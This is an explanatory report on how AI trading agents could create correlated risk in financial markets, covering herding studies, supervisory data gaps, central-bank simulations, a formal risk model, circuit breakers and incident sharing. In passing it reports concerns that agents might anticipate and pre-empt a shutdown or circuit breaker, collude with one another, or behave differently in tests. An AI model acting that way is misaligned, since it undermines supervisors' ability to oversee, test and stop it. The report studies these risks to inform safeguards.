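Evidence is mixed on whether agents would herd, meaning copy one another's trades. In Federal Reserve experiments that Ren and colleagues describe, language-model agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. Similar prompts also led to correlated behaviour in a simulated market. These results may be compatible, since agents that ignore each other can still act alike if they receive the same rating. How agents would behave in live markets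 is untested.

Using different vendors would probably reduce the danger but not remove it. In one study, most models favoured technology stocks and large companies, and in the Vanguard study, two leading models shared many of their errors.

### Gaps in the supervisors' data

Supervisors can combine data from many firms, but they collect little about AI. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 for its October 2025 report and received 28 responses. Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data on AI every year, and none collected it more often. Only a few collected any data on correlated behaviour in markets.

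The FSB distinguishes direct indicators, which measure a danger itself, from proxies. For correlated behaviour, it reports that direct indicators, such as measures of how AI models interact or the results of stress tests, "are not currently available". It suggests three proxies:

- the number of firms that use each widely used model or source of training data
- statistical links between AI use and the volatility or correlation of prices
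- the degree of autonomy that AI systems have in important markets

The first is the easiest to collect but can mislead. Five large dealers that use the same model to decide when to sell might pose much more danger to the bond market than fifty firms that use it to summarise emails. In UK survey data, the three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of the suppliers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022, but these figures don't measure how much trading depended on those suppliers.

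Using the second proxy requires separating the effect of AI from everything else that moves prices. The FSB cites a study that linked ChatGPT outages to trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Outages are useful here because they suddenly interrupt the use of AI for reasons usually unrelated to the market.

Firms that modify a vendor's model also report it inconsistently, some as a third-party model and others as their own. If ten firms adapted the same model and five called theirs internal, a survey of third-party models would miss those five. Many vendors are also outside financial supervisors' authority. The UK can bring a vendor under supervision by designating it a critical third party, but the Treasury had designated none by April 2026, according to a letter from the Bank of England.

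Trading records would provide more direct evidence. The economists Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny devised a measure of herding that compares the share of firms buying one security with the average share across all securities, then subtracts the difference expected by chance. Suppose half of all trades are purchases, but 18 of the 20 firms that trade one stock buy it. The difference is 40 percentage points. About 9 points would be expected by chance, which leaves 31. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied this measure to live trading by AI agents. Such a study would need to compare the agents with human traders or simpler algorithms, because good news can give everyone a sound reason to buy.

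### Simulating a market of agents

Central banks are building such a comparison in a simulated market. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, describes a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with others that use language models, and look for conditions that strengthen or weaken correlated decisions. A BIS outline, also titled *Project Logos*, adds stress tests and possible ways to change the simulated managers' behaviour. The work was still under way in November 2026.

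In June, the Bank of England's deputy governor explained the concern behind this work in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). Agents that respond alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives have drifted. The simulations could also test whether giving agents objectives that reflect public policy would help. For example, an agent might accept a slightly lower return in exchange for selling more slowly when prices are falling.

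Other officials raised similar concerns in November. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr spoke about traders relying on a small group of models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents might also collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

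### Why adding firms doesn't spread the risk

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, set out the most detailed theory of the problem. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. Their model starts with a single agent and adapts a standard formula for credit losses:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance each day of making a trade that loses 20% of a £50 million position. Its expected loss is 0.001 × 0.2 × £50 million, or £10,000 a day. For 100 such agents, each at a different firm, the expected loss is £1 million a day, whether or not they share a model. If their faults are independent, one firm loses £10 million about every ten trading days on average. If the fault is in a shared model, all 100 firms lose £10 million on the same day, a total of £1 billion, about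 once every four years on average.

In practice, agents would probably share only some of their faults. A textbook formula shows what this does to the benefit of having many firms. If each firm's loss has a standard deviation of σ and any two firms' losses have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss across n firms is

σ √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, this is 0.49σ for 20 firms, and it never falls below 0.45σ however many firms join. Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar floor for expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. They also show that agents can develop a common risk without a shared shock if they defer to each other more during a crisis.

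The theory's strongest conclusion is that monitoring and intervention while agents are running can't reduce the chance of an irreversible system-wide event. Only measures taken beforehand can, such as limiting how many firms depend on one model. But the theory assumes that review can't intercept an irreversible action and that nothing done at runtime affects when one occurs, and under those assumptions monitoring can't help. Some real losses build up through thousands of trades, as at Knight Capital, so stopping partway can prevent much of the damage. The theory fits best where one action does all the harm at once, such as an irrevocable payment.

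Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and say that calibrating their model to real data is an open problem. Their theory is a good reason for supervisors to find out how many firms depend on the same AI model, but supervisors can't yet use the theory to determine how many is too many.

### Stopping the whole market

Stock exchanges can halt trading across a market without knowing which firm or model is at fault. They already have circuit breakers, rules that stop trading after a large fall in prices. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally halts trading for 15 minutes, as it did four times in March 2020. The Bank of England is exploring similar safeguards against faulty AI models. A pause would give firms time to check their agents and find buyers.

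Daníelsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, doubts that this approach will work for AI. He argues that a firm does best to hold or buy after a small shock, which steadies the market, but to sell before everyone else if it fears bankruptcy. AI can make both responses faster, so a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. By then, firms may depend on AI to function, and switching it off could cause more disruption than leaving it on. The systems might also anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it, for example by selling before a circuit breaker stops them.

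Part of this disagreement comes from treating a trading halt and a model shutdown as the same thing. A circuit breaker stops trading but leaves the firms' systems running, so a bank can still check payments for fraud and calculate its exposures. Daníelsson's objection is much stronger against an order to switch off a widely used model, which could stop those tasks as well. A firm-level kill switch has the same drawback on a smaller scale.

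A speaker at the ECB's 2026 forum in Sintra said that circuit breakers and kill switches may also be less effective in private or fragmented markets. An exchange can halt trading in the shares it lists, but many bonds and loans are traded directly between firms. If agents can't sell shares during a halt, they might sell bonds instead.

Daníelsson's alternative is for central banks to commit in advance to lend or buy when a crisis reaches a set point. If agents know that the central bank will step in after prices fall by 8%, they have less reason to adopt strategies that pay off only after a fall of 12%. But firms may take bigger risks because they expect the support, or push prices down to trigger it. Nor can this support simply replace a halt, because it could expose the central bank to large losses, while a halt costs it nothing directly.

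### Sharing incidents and giving supervisors access

Shared incident data would help most with faults that several firms experience at once. Suppose 20 firms use the same vendor, and each has its own test set of 400 cases like the one described earlier. A supervisor investigates whenever at least four of them report an alert on the same night. If false alerts are independent, they would trigger an investigation about once in five years. An update that each firm would detect 37% of the time would trigger an investigation 97% of the time. In practice, a busy night on the vendor's servers could cause false alerts at several firms, so the supervisor might need a higher threshold.

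The FSB already has a common format, FIRE, for reporting operational and cyber incidents, and suggests using it for incidents involving AI. But incident reports would miss 20 firms selling bonds on the same day, because no system at any of them has failed. To detect such selling, a supervisor needs to combine the firms' trading data or test how their agents would respond to the same shock.

Daníelsson proposes a dashboard of the models in use, their functions, major updates, incidents and signs that firms are moving together. He also suggests direct links through which a supervisor's AI could query the AI systems at firms. A supervisor could describe a sudden rise in interest rates to all 20 trading agents and add up the bonds they would sell. If each agent would sell £40 million, no firm would see a problem, but the supervisor would see £800 million of sales. Firms might not have to share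 their data or open their models to inspection, which Daníelsson warns could make them easier to attack.

The agents' answers might not match what they would do in a real crisis. Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests. An agent's first answer also leaves out how it would react to the other agents' sales. The supervisor could lower the price to reflect the combined sales, ask again, and repeat this until the orders settle or the simulated market collapses.
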